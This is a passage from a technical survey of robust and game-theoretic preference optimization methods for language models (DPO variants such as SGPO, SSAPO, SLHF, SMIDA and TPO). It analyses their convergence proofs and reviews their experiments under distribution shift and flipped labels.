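Suppose that no pair's loss ever has a gradient longer than $G$ or a second derivative above $L$ in any direction. The second derivative of $\Phi_\tau$ is the weighted average of the pairs' second derivatives plus $1/\tau$ times the weighted variance of their gradients, so it is at most $M = L + G^2/\tau$. A gradient step of size $1/M$ therefore lowers $\Phi_\tau$ by at least $\|\nabla\Phi_\tau\|^2/(2M)$. DPO starts with every loss at $\log 2$, and no loss can fall below zero, so the slope can't stay large for long:

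$$\min_{t < T} \|\nabla\Phi_\tau(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2M\log 2}{T}.$$

Finding a policy where the slope is at most $\epsilon$ takes at most $2M\log 2/\epsilon^2$ steps.

Without the penalty, for example under a cap on each weight, the worst-case loss $\Phi$ has kinks, and its Moreau envelope $\Phi_\lambda$ is the quantity to follow. Adding $\frac{L}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ makes $\Phi$ convex. With $\lambda = 1/(2L)$, a step of size $a$ along the gradient at any best reply then gives

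$$\Phi_\lambda(\theta_{t+1}) \le \Phi_\lambda(\theta_t) - \frac{a}{2}\|\nabla\Phi_\lambda(\theta_t)\|^2 + La^2G^2.$$

Summing over $T$ steps and choosing the best $a$ bounds the average squared slope by $4G\sqrt{L\log 2/T}$, so the number of steps grows like $1/\epsilon^4$. If $G$ and $L$ are both 1, the bounds are:

| Adversary | Steps to a slope of 0.1 | Steps to a slope of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
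| KL penalty, temperature 1 | 277 | 27,700 |
| KL penalty, temperature 0.01 | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| Fixed set of weights, no penalty | 111,000 | 1.1 billion |

These are upper limits, and training may be much faster. For comparison, Pásztor and colleagues train their smaller models for 1,000 steps.

These assumptions are doubtful for a language model. In the earlier toy network, whose margin is the product $uv$, the loss at $u = 0$ has a gradient of length $|v|/2$, so no finite $G$ holds for every setting of the parameters. The bounds apply only if training stays in a region where $G$ and $L$ are finite, and choosing the step size requires knowing both constants.

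The argument also uses weights computed over the whole dataset, but KLDPO computes them within each batch, so its steps follow the gradient of a different objective, the average of $\Phi_\tau$ over batches. For the five-pair example at temperature 1, $\Phi_\tau$ is 1.065 on the full data and averages 0.890 over batches of two. Training can still converge, but to a stationary point of a game with a weaker adversary, which can only reweight pairs within a batch.

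Even if every premise holds, the guarantee does not rule out convergence to a policy that fits wrong labels. The gradients vanish as a policy fits every label in the data, right or wrong, so such a policy meets the convergence condition as well as a good policy does.

Both bounds assume that the adversary always plays its best reply. If that reply takes too much computation, the players can use two-timescale updates instead. *Two-timescale gradient descent ascent algorithms for nonconvex minimax optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) studies these updates, and Pásztor and colleagues cite it for its guarantees in nonconvex–concave games. Formenti and colleagues explain that the fast player stays near its best reply while the slow player changes little, so the slow player's steps approximate descent on the worst-case loss. An adversary with a KL penalty has little need for these updates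 because its best reply is easy to compute.

An adversary that alters the text is harder to handle, because its payoff need not be concave. Suppose a pair has a margin of 4, and the adversary can shift the margin by $\delta$ with a penalty of $0.05\,\delta^2$, so that its payoff is the loss minus the penalty. Gradient ascent from $\delta = 0$ stops at −0.22, where the payoff is 0.020, but the best reply is −9.97, where the payoff is 1.00. A policy trained against the reply that gradient ascent finds would hardly account for the real worst case.

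A larger penalty removes this problem. If the penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\delta^2$ with $\gamma$ above 1/4, the payoff is concave, because the second derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin never exceeds 1/4. When the adversary shifts embeddings instead, the effect on the margin depends on the network, so no such general threshold exists. The cap on shifts in Jian and Yang's TPO may exclude the distant replies, but it doesn't make the payoff concave.

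### Log-linear policies

For a log-linear policy, the DPO loss is convex in the parameters, and so is $\Phi_\tau$. Adding a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ for distance from the fixed starting point $\theta_0$ makes the objective strongly convex. Let $M$ now include $\mu$. Gradient descent with step $1/M$ then gives

$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{M}\Big)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2.$$

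This is linear convergence of the last iterate, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. If $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features has length at most 1, then $G = 1$ and $L = 1/4$. With $\mu = 0.1$, cutting the distance by a factor of 100 takes at most 120 steps at temperature 1 and about 9,200 at temperature 0.01. But both penalties change the solution, and each step requires computing the loss on every pair.

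Mandal and colleagues prove a guarantee for training in batches, under a total-variation adversary of radius $\rho$. Their theorem concerns a linear reward model with features of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most $F$. After order $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, the average of the parameters has an expected worst-case loss within order $\epsilon$ of the minimum, provided that the batch size $b$ satisfies

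$$\frac{b}{\log b} \ge O\Big(\frac{F^2(1+2\rho)^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big).$$

Mandal and colleagues state rates of the same order for their robust version of DPO. With a constant of one, $F = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, an accuracy of 0.1 needs batches of about 1,000 pairs. An accuracy of 0.01 needs about 174,000, nearly three times as many as the UltraFeedback dataset's 60,000. The averaging also relies on convexity. For reward models where convexity fails, their algorithm instead keeps the best model it finds, which the theorem doesn't cover.

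The required batch size comes from a bound on the difference between the worst-case loss on the full data and its average over batches. Mandal and colleagues bound this difference at order $\sqrt{\log b/b}$. Their bound can't hold for every dataset under total variation, because it doesn't depend on how rare the worst pair is.

Suppose a dataset contains the same comparison a million times, with one label reversed, and the model's margin on the majority label is $u > 0$. An adversary with radius 0.1 moves a tenth of the weight to the reversed label, which makes the worst-case loss $\ell(u) + 0.1u$. At $u = 5$ this is 0.507. If the data is split into batches of 1,000, only one batch in a thousand contains the reversed label, so the worst-case loss within each batch averages 0.007. Larger batches don't remove this difference if the reversed label also becomes rarer.

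The gap changes the margin that training reaches. On the full data, the best margin is 2.20, with a worst-case loss of 0.325. Minimizing the batch objective instead gives a margin of 9.2, which raises the worst-case loss on the full data to 0.92. The larger margin is better if the dissenting label is a mistake, but this is an accidental effect of small batches, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

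An adversary limited by chi-squared divergence can't exploit such a rare label, because putting a tenth of the weight on one pair in a million would produce a divergence of about 5,000. Mandal and colleagues adapt their argument from earlier work that bounded the bias for chi-squared divergence, but going from batches to the full data is much safer with that divergence.

Mandal and colleagues' policy-optimization step converges faster. It uses natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a log-linear policy, they report that order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps are enough to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, with about $1/\epsilon^4$ samples per step. If the constant is one, each step needs 10,000 samples for an accuracy of 0.1 and 100 million for 0.01.

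The result also requires a concentrability condition. If $\pi^*$ is the target policy, the weighted average of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

must stay below a constant at every step. This is a heavy demand for long responses. If each token contributes a factor of 1.05 independently of the others, the expectation is about 17,000 for a response of 200 tokens. In any case, the matrix would have as many rows as the model has parameters. Mandal and colleagues' experiments use PPO, so the theorem concerns a different algorithm from the one they test.

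For weights on groups, a standard argument from online learning gives a rate. The policy takes gradient steps while the adversary updates $K$ group weights by exponentiated gradient. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and $B$, gradients have length at most $G$, and the best policy is at distance $D$ from the start. Adding the two players' regrets shows that, with suitable step sizes, the averaged parameters have a worst-group loss within

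$$\frac{DG + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the minimum. The number of groups matters little because it enters through a logarithm. With all three constants at 1, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 379 steps for six groups and 1,119 steps if each of 60,000 pairs is its own group. But the policy must be log-linear for the averaging to work, and the adversary must see every group's loss at each step. The last iterate can keep circling, as it did in the two-label game.

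### When the weights lead

If the weights lead and a separate objective $F$ judges the trained policy, convergence depends on how the policy responds to a change in weights. With a log-linear policy and the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$, every weighting has one best policy, and

$$\|\theta^*(w) - \theta^*(w')\| \le \frac{G}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^n |w_i - w'_i|.$$

To see why, take the gradient of the objective under weights $w$ at the policy that is best under $w'$. The penalty's gradient is the same under both weightings, so only $\sum_i (w_i - w'_i)\nabla\ell_i$ remains, and its length is at most $G\sum_i|w_i - w'_i|$. Because the objective is strongly convex, a small gradient at this policy means that it is close to the best policy under $w$.

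The leader's objective is then smooth if $F$ is, and projected gradient descent on the data weights brings the norm of the projected gradient down to $\epsilon$ in order $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. This guarantees only an approximate stationary point, because the leader's problem is generally not convex. The bound becomes useless as $\mu$ approaches zero. A network that can fit the same labels in many ways may jump between solutions after a tiny change in the data weights.

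The rate also requires exact gradients, and a gradient estimated by looking ahead one training step can have the wrong sign. Suppose the follower's second derivatives are 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Let the leader's gradient be $(1, -0.1)$ and some pair's gradient be $(0.2, 1)$. The one-step method uses their dot product, $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, and raises the pair's weight. The exact calculation divides each term by the second derivative in that direction, which gives $0.2 - 10 = -9.8$, so the weight should fall. The pair helps at first but hurts once the policy has moved far enough in the second, flatter direction. The method of Qu and colleagues looks ahead by one step and can therefore make this error.

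### A policy against shifts in its margins

In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), the method of Chu and colleagues, the policy leads and the adversary moves its margins. Let $\hat\alpha(\pi)$ be the distribution of the policy's margins on the data. The policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\alpha:\, W_1(\alpha, \hat\alpha(\pi)) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \alpha}[\log \sigma(\xi)],$$

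where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance with cost $|\xi - \xi'|$. Chu and colleagues state that this game has an equilibrium and that alternating updates converge to it linearly from nearby starting points. They contrast this with STA-RLHF, which they say has no such guarantee.

The existence theorem fails if margins can take any value, because the adversary has no best reply. For a single pair with margin 0 and a radius of 0.1, moving all the mass down by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.051. Moving 1% of it down by 10 raises the loss by 0.093, and moving 0.1% down by 100 raises it by 0.099. The adversary can always do slightly better by moving less mass further, but the increase never reaches 0.1. The proof relies on a Wasserstein ball on the real line being compact, but these replies don't converge to any distribution in the ball under that distance. Restricting margins to a fixed window, as SGPO's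 algorithm does within each round, removes the problem.

The convergence theorem has two assumptions. The policy's objective, including a penalty on the size of its step, must be strongly concave near the solution, and the margins must respond smoothly to the policy's parameters. Chu and colleagues print the policy's update as

$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\pi \Big\{ \min_{\alpha:\, W_1(\alpha, \hat\alpha(\pi_t)) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}[\log \sigma(\xi)] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\pi - \pi_t\|^2 \Big\}.$$

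The minimum depends on the old policy $\pi_t$ but not on the new policy $\pi$. Taken literally, the update only minimizes the penalty, so the policy never changes. The proof instead uses the expectation of $\log\sigma$ at the new policy's own margins, which depends on $\pi$ but no longer on the adversary's $\alpha$. A meaningful update has to attach the adversary's reply to the individual pairs, for example as weights or margin shifts.

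Under such a reading, the proof still needs the adversary's reply to change smoothly with the policy. It shows that two nearby policies have similar worst-case *values* and derives from this that their worst-case *distributions* are also close. This doesn't follow, because a function can have two minimizers that are far apart but have the same value.

With the exact loss and a fixed window, the conclusion happens to be true. The loss is convex, so the adversary uses its budget best by pushing the lowest margins to the bottom of the window. A small change in the margins then changes the reply by at most the same amount. But SGPO's algorithm approximates the loss with straight lines, which creates ties. Suppose two equally weighted pairs have margins of −1 and 0 on the same line segment, with room below them. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can lower either margin by 0.2 for the same gain,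 so the same policy allows two replies that are 0.2 apart.

A second gap in the proof concerns the penalty on the policy's step. Let $\mu_0$ be the strong concavity of the objective without the penalty. Let $c$ measure how strongly a change in the policy alters its own gradient through the adversary's reply. The proof claims that each round multiplies the distance from the solution by at most $c/(\mu_0+\lambda)$, which a large $\lambda$ makes as small as one likes. But it compares $\pi_{t+1}$, whose penalty is centred on $\pi_t$, with a solution whose penalty is centred on itself. The difference between the centres adds a term, and the factor becomes

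$$\frac{c + \lambda}{\mu_0 + \lambda}.$$

This is below 1 only if $\mu_0 > c$, whatever $\lambda$ is. With $c = 1$:

| $\mu_0$ | $\lambda$ | Factor in the proof | Factor with the moving centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.01 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The proof's factor is implausible even before checking the algebra. A very large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to where it was, so it can't also bring the policy 99% of the way to the solution in one round.

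The corrected bound doesn't prove that the updates diverge, because it allows for an adversary whose reply pushes the policy further from the solution. In a zero-sum game, the reply may push it back. In the two-label game with a KL penalty of 0.1, the reply pulls the margin towards zero with $c = 2.5$, and the DPO loss contributes $\mu_0 = 0.25$. If the policy fully optimizes its penalized objective against each reply, the margin near the equilibrium changes by the factor

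$$\frac{\lambda - 2.5}{\lambda + 0.25}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is −10 and the players diverge, but at $\lambda = 2$ it is −0.22 and they converge quickly, so a large $\lambda$ does help here. The published proof for SGPO doesn't use the fact that the adversary opposes the policy, but a sound theorem would have to use it.

A language model is unlikely to provide the missing concavity. Even for a log-linear policy, each preference pair adds curvature in only one direction, so 60,000 pairs leave almost all directions flat in a model with billions of parameters. That curvature also shrinks as margins grow. Chu and colleagues suggest that a small learning rate and weight decay can replace the step penalty. A small learning rate keeps each policy near the last one, as $\lambda$ does, but weight decay pulls parameters towards a fixed point, which adds to $\mu_0$ and also moves the solution.

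The practical algorithm, Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO), also runs for only three rounds and adds new pairs labelled by the current policy in each one, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed dataset. Even if each round multiplied the distance to the equilibrium by 0.9, three rounds would remove only 27% of it.

The printed algorithm may not use the adversary. In it, the adversary divides pair $i$ into shares $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iK}$ that must sum to one, with one share for each of the $K$ lines used in place of the loss. The algorithm then weights each pair by the sum of its shares, which is always 1, so the policy update is ordinary DPO. Chu and colleagues also mention an optional penalty that pulls each margin towards the adversary's choice, which would change the update. They report different results for different radii, so their code may use the adversary's reply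 in a way that the algorithm doesn't show.

### Games between two policies

Other Stackelberg games have cleaner theorems because both players are policies and the payoff for each pair of responses is fixed. In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback (SLHF), the leader $\pi$ answers a prompt $x$ with $y$. The follower $\omega$ sees both and answers with $y'$. A fixed model gives the probability $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that people prefer the leader's response. Pásztor and colleagues solve

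$$\max_\pi \min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] + \tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, \omega_{\text{ref}}) - \tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL terms are averages over prompts and, for the follower, over the leader's responses. They prove that the solution is unique if both penalties are positive.

Moving in sequence can remove the need to randomize. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Without penalties, if two policies choose simultaneously, each chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30% at equilibrium. In SLHF, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B, leaving the leader with 40%, 35% and 25% support respectively, so the leader always chooses A.

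Pásztor and colleagues train both players with StackelbergGDA, which takes simultaneous gradient steps, with a larger step for the follower, and then projects each policy back onto valid probabilities. The objective is concave in the leader's probabilities and convex in the follower's, so standard theory guarantees that the average policies converge in $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ steps. Pásztor and colleagues have no guarantee for the last iterate. They explain that known linear rates require strong convexity in Euclidean distance, which KL divergence lacks.

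The leader's penalty is strongly convex because the second derivative of KL divergence at a probability $p$ is $1/p$, which is never below 1. The obstacle seems to be that the linear rates also need an upper limit on this derivative, and $1/p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In addition, the follower's penalty weights each of the leader's responses by its probability, so it has almost no effect after responses that the leader rarely gives.

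For language models, even the average-iterate guarantee doesn't apply. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that the concave–convex property may not hold when neural networks replace tables of probabilities. Their practical version also uses one network for both roles, with different prompts, so the theory of two separate players doesn't describe its training. Each follower update changes the leader too, and the ratio between the two step sizes becomes a weight on the follower's part of a joint loss.

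Stackelberg Mirror Descent–Ascent (SMIDA), the algorithm of Formenti and colleagues, does have a last-iterate theorem. Their game searches for comparisons that a group of preference models finds difficult. The payoff $u(x,y,y')$ is the variance of the models' predictions for the two responses. The leader tries to keep it low and the follower tries to raise it, with KL penalties $\tau_L$ and $\tau_F$. Because the follower sees the leader's actual response, it faces a separate problem for each $(x,y)$. Its best reply multiplies the reference probability of each $y'$ by a factor that grows with the payoff, then rescales the products to sum to one:

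$$\omega^* \propto \omega_{\text{ref}}\; e^{u/\tau_F}.$$

If $Z_F(x,y)$ is the sum of the products before rescaling, the response $y$ costs the leader $r(x,y) = \tau_F \log Z_F(x,y)$, and the leader's equilibrium policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(-r(x,y)/\tau_L).$$

For example, suppose the leader has two responses, and the follower has two replies to each. The follower's payoffs are 0 and 0.2 after the first response, and 0 and 1 after the second. With both penalties at 0.5 and uniform reference policies, the leader's losses for the two responses are 0.11 and 0.72, and it gives the first, safer response 77% of the time.

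SMIDA approaches this equilibrium by updating every entry in both tables:

$$\omega_{t+1} \propto \omega_t^{\,1-\eta_F\tau_F}\,\omega_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_F\tau_F}\,\exp(\eta_F u), \qquad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta_L\tau_L}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_L\tau_L}\,\exp(-\eta_L \hat r_t).$$

Here $\eta_F$ and $\eta_L$ are step sizes, and $\hat r_t$ is the leader's cost against the current follower. The theorem requires finite sets of prompts and responses, reference policies that give every response some probability, and

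$$0 < \eta_L\tau_L < \eta_F\tau_F \le 1.$$

The follower's KL divergence from equilibrium is then at most a constant times $(1-\eta_F\tau_F)^t$, and the leader's is at most a constant times $(1-\eta_L\tau_L)^t$. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, both penalties are 0.1, $\eta_F\tau_F = 0.5$ and $\eta_L\tau_L = 0.1$, the follower's bound falls below 0.01 after 10 steps and the leader's after 68.

The proof starts by taking logarithms of the follower's update, which shows that $\log\omega_t - \log\omega^*$ shrinks by the factor $1-\eta_F\tau_F$ at each step, apart from a constant that normalization removes. The corresponding difference for the leader shrinks in the same way, except that each step adds an error of $\eta_L(r - \hat r_t)$. Formenti and colleagues show that $r - \hat r_t$ equals $\tau_F$ times the follower's KL divergence from its best reply, so the error disappears as the follower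 converges.

The follower's best reply to each response doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that response, so it doesn't change as the leader updates. Convergence therefore doesn't depend on which player is faster. If the leader is faster, the same recursion converges at the follower's rate. With $\eta_F\tau_F = 1$, the follower reaches its equilibrium policy in one update. If the theorem also allowed $\eta_L\tau_L = 1$, the leader would reach its own in the next update. The linear rate thus describes gradual convergence to an equilibrium that the two formulas give directly.

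The tables can't be stored or updated for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. A neural policy shares its parameters among all responses, so raising the probability of one also changes others, and the logarithms no longer shrink by a common factor. Formenti and colleagues train their neural version with sampled policy gradients. In preliminary experiments, training was highly sensitive to both learning rates and often became unstable. Ordinary warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually, wasn't enough to fix this. They also had to start both players at the same rate and gradually raise the follower's relative to the leader's.

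### From two policies to data weights

Data weighting also lacks the fixed payoff that makes SMIDA's proof work. The adversary's payoff from a preference pair is the pair's current loss, which changes whenever the policy does. Suppose an adversary with KL penalty $\tau$ and step size $\eta$ updates its weights as SMIDA's follower would:

$$w_{t+1,i} \propto w_{t,i}^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\exp(\eta\,\ell_i(\theta_t)).$$

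Let $e_t$ be the largest error in the logarithm of any ratio between two weights, compared with the best reply to $\theta_t$. Let $s_t$ be the largest difference between the changes in two pairs' losses during the policy's step. The calculation in SMIDA's proof now gives

$$e_{t+1} \le (1-\eta\tau)\,e_t + \frac{s_t}{\tau}.$$

If $s_t$ stays at $s$, the error bound converges to $s/(\eta\tau^2)$ instead of zero. With $s = 0.01$ and $\eta\tau = 0.5$, the ratio between two weights may be off by a factor of up to 1.2 at $\tau = 0.1$ and up to 7.4 at $\tau = 0.01$. The weights converge only if the policy slows down, and proving that it does requires separate assumptions about the policy.

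The leader's formula also fails for the DPO loss. In SMIDA, $\pi^*$ has a closed form because the leader's expected cost, apart from the KL penalty, is linear in its probabilities. The DPO loss depends on the logarithms of two probabilities inside another logarithm, and the same response may appear in several pairs. No comparable formula gives the best policy for a set of weights, even for a policy that stores every probability separately.

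## What the experiments show

The theorems guarantee little about the final policy when a language model trains against changing weights, so the case for these methods depends on experiments, which use models of at most 8 billion parameters. There is some evidence that worst-case methods help when prompts or preferences change after training. When labels are wrong, methods that give less weight to suspicious pairs mostly do better.

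### SSAPO and its ablations

Chu and colleagues first train a policy with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. In each later round, the policy answers new prompts, labels its own pairs of answers, and trains on them against an adversary that moves its margins. Mistral-7B goes through three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, and LLaMA-3-8B goes through two. The paper describes the 2,000 seed labels as human, although UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores.

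The main benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores answers in multi-turn conversations from 0 to 10. The closest competitor is Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), in which the policy also labels its own pairs but is trained without an adversary.

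| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the seed pairs | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 24.44% | 35.82% | 6.68 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, DPO on the seed pairs | 20.61% | 18.04% | – |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SPA | 21.85% | 24.95% | 7.86 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.33% | 40.12% | 8.03 |

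SSAPO has by far the highest win rates. On MT-Bench, however, Mistral scores lower with SSAPO than with SPA, or even with DPO on the seed pairs alone. Mistral-7B with SSAPO also beats the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large, whose length-controlled win rate is 21.4%. The smaller model is unlikely to be more capable, so some of the gain probably comes from a style of answer that the judge favors.

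Chu and colleagues took most of the competitors' figures from the SPA paper instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in training set-up may also contribute. A better test of the adversary is to change only its radius. At radius zero, SSAPO is DPO on self-labelled pairs with no adversary. An earlier version of the paper, *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* (2025), gives these results for Mistral:

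| Radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 19.76% | 24.44% | 22.42% | 23.20% | 19.78% |
| Raw win rate | 26.58% | 35.82% | 32.30% | 32.92% | 25.84% |

SSAPO's length-controlled lead over SPA is 9.05 points, and 4.37 of those points remain when the adversary is switched off. The adversary can therefore account for at most about half of the lead. This may be an overestimate, because the headline result uses whichever of four radii scored best on the benchmark itself. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 24% has a standard error of up to 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone.

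Results also vary between training runs. The same version of the paper repeats the Mistral experiment with three different sets of seed pairs. The length-controlled win rates are 22.43%, 23.20% and 23.75%, all above the 19.76% at radius zero, which is the best evidence that the adversary helps. The raw win rates are 29.10%, 32.92% and 24.47%, a spread nearly as large as the adversary's effect on that measure. They rise with the length of the answers, which are 61% longer on average in the second run than in the third. Chu and colleagues suggest that the results fluctuate because they didn't retune the radius for each seed set. Because the three runs use different data, they don't measure how much the result varies with the random seed alone, and there is only one run at radius zero for comparison.

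Other ablations are harder to reconcile with the theory. SSAPO approximates the DPO loss with straight lines, and using more lines should bring it closer to the ideal adversary. The length-controlled win rate is 22.89% with five lines and 23.20% with six, but 19.05% with seven. The drop is almost as large as the gain attributed to the adversary. Chu and colleagues suspect that the extra line complicates the optimization or amplifies small errors.

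The group size, the number of pairs the adversary considers together, raises a bigger problem. The paper gives 100 as the default, but its table of group sizes reports a win rate of 13.70% for 100, compared with 24.44% in the main results. Groups of 200 and 300 reach 14.81% and 16.95%. All three win rates are below the result without an adversary, and the adversary's computing time rises from 45 to 630 minutes as the groups grow. The runs in this table may have stopped after an early round or used other settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

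Chu and colleagues also flip 500 of the seed labels, or 25%. Mistral's two win rates fall from 26.90% to 19.70% and from 31.93% to 18.51%, relative drops of 27% and 42%. These are substantial losses for a method meant to keep noisy labels from disrupting training. LLaMA's win rate, however, rises from 33.33% to 43.74%. Robustness could explain a small loss, but not a ten-point gain from adding wrong labels. Differences between runs or settings are a more likely cause, and if they can produce a ten-point change here, they can also produce the 4.7-point difference between radius 0 and radius 0.01.

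The figures before and after label flipping compare SSAPO only with itself. Testing whether the adversary protects against wrong labels would require training on the same flipped labels at radius zero. It would also help to know which weights the policy received, because if they were all 1, as in the printed algorithm, any differences between radii would be due to chance. The starting point for Mistral varies from table to table: 24.44% in the main results, 23.20% in the tests of seed data and number of lines, 13.70% in the table of group sizes, and 26.90% in the test with flipped labels.

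### Changed prompts and preferences

Xu and colleagues designed their experiments around shifts in preferences. In one, they train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, using the reward model ArmoRM to decide which response wins, and evaluate them on different objectives from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. They report that ordinary DPO deteriorates when the training and evaluation rewards differ, and that WDPO and KLDPO do better across their tasks. The labels in this design are all correct by the standard used in training, but that standard changes at evaluation, which is the case where the cautious margins of worst-case training make sense.

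Mandal and colleagues change the prompts instead. They train Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on the Unified-Feedback dataset and test them on two others, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. They report an average improvement across robust reward models, robust policy optimization and robust DPO, so it doesn't depend on one training method. The reward models are scored on how often they rank two given responses correctly, and better ranking doesn't guarantee that a policy will write good responses.

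Jian and Yang supply a more independent check on WDPO, because they test it as a competitor to their own method, TPO. They build preference pairs from a dataset of emotional text and create four kinds of shift:

- Group shift changes the mix of six clusters of examples.
- Prompt shift replaces words in the prompts with synonyms.
- Preference shift changes the balance between the two reward functions that determine the labels.
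- Combined shift applies all three at once.

The models are Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.2 with 1 billion. The table shows how often each one orders the test pairs correctly.

| Method | Qwen, no shift | Qwen, combined shift | LLaMA, no shift | LLaMA, combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87% | 82.60% | 88.75% | 87.44% |
| WDPO | 84.87% | 84.21% | 87.53% | 86.71% |
| TPO with group weights only | 84.90% | 82.06% | 89.03% | 87.54% |
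| Dr. DPO | 84.81% | 81.27% | 84.16% | 85.51% |

On Qwen, WDPO scores 2 points below DPO without a shift and 1.6 points above it under the combined shift, the expected trade-off for robust training. On LLaMA, it is worse than DPO in both cases. Ordinary DPO loses 4.3 points under the shift on Qwen but only 1.3 on LLaMA, so WDPO had less loss to prevent on LLaMA. This may explain the different results, but two models are too few to establish it.

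Group weights alone, the part of TPO that is purely data weighting, make little difference. Under the combined shift, they change DPO's average accuracy by −0.5 points on Qwen and +0.1 on LLaMA. Worst-group accuracy, where they should help most, changes by only −0.3 points on Qwen and +0.3 on LLaMA. Shifting the prompts' embeddings has a much larger effect. On Qwen, this alone raises average accuracy under the combined shift to 84.37% and worst-group accuracy from 76.40% to 79.65%. Full TPO reaches 85.25% and 79.94%, and it has the best average accuracy under every shift on both models. Most of the evidence for TPO's adversary therefore concerns its changes to the text rather than its weights.

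Dr. DPO is less accurate than DPO on average under every shift and on both models. The change in preferences can't be the main cause, even though a policy that learns to ignore minority labels should do poorly when the minority's view becomes more common. Preference shift narrows the gap between the two methods, from 4.6 points to 4.0 on LLaMA and from 2.1 to 0.7 on Qwen. Dr. DPO's accuracy on LLaMA is higher with the combined shift than without it, which shows that the test sets differ in difficulty as well as in distribution.

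Jian and Yang also compare TPO with DPO on six general benchmarks, using LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The clearest gain is on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 75.4 with DPO and between 77.5 and 79.6 with TPO, depending on the label radius. At the best of the three radii, its average over all six benchmarks is 1.2 points higher than with DPO, and more than half of that gain comes from IFEval. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, stay within half a point of DPO's. On difficult mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model does slightly worse with TPO at every radius.

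### Flipped labels

Few experiments compare worst-case methods with discounting methods on the same wrong labels. Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with Dr. DPO and found that DPO-PRO did worse on UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped, but better on their health-programme task. Jian and Yang made a second comparison on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, flipping labels in the training data and testing on clean ones.

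When labels are flipped at random, rDPO does best, as expected, because it is designed to correct for random flips. TPO generally beats DPO and performs about as well as Dr. DPO. The second kind of attack flips the pairs on which the reward model that produced the labels is most confident. Under this attack, Dr. DPO does well when few labels are wrong, but TPO outperforms every other method when many are.

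This reversal fits what is known about Dr. DPO's weights. They discount a few wrong labels on obvious pairs, but once there are enough such labels to teach the policy the wrong pattern, they discount the correct labels instead. TPO has no such feedback from the policy to the weights. Jian and Yang attribute TPO's result to its penalty on large positive margins, which limits how confident the policy becomes in any label. For pairs with a positive margin, this penalty is identical to that of conservative DPO (cDPO), so the result may come more from limiting confidence than from worst-case weights.

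Qu and colleagues give the most detailed numbers on discounting. They train Llama-2-7B for one pass over the TL;DR summarization dataset and Anthropic's HH dialogue dataset, after flipping 20, 30 or 40% of the labels at random. They use GPT-5.1 to compare each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy data. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a method that does as well as DPO scores 1. The last column gives the share of the total learned weight that falls on flipped labels, calculated from the mean weights they report.

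| Data and flip rate | Learned weights | Dr. DPO | rDPO | cDPO | Weight on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 10% |
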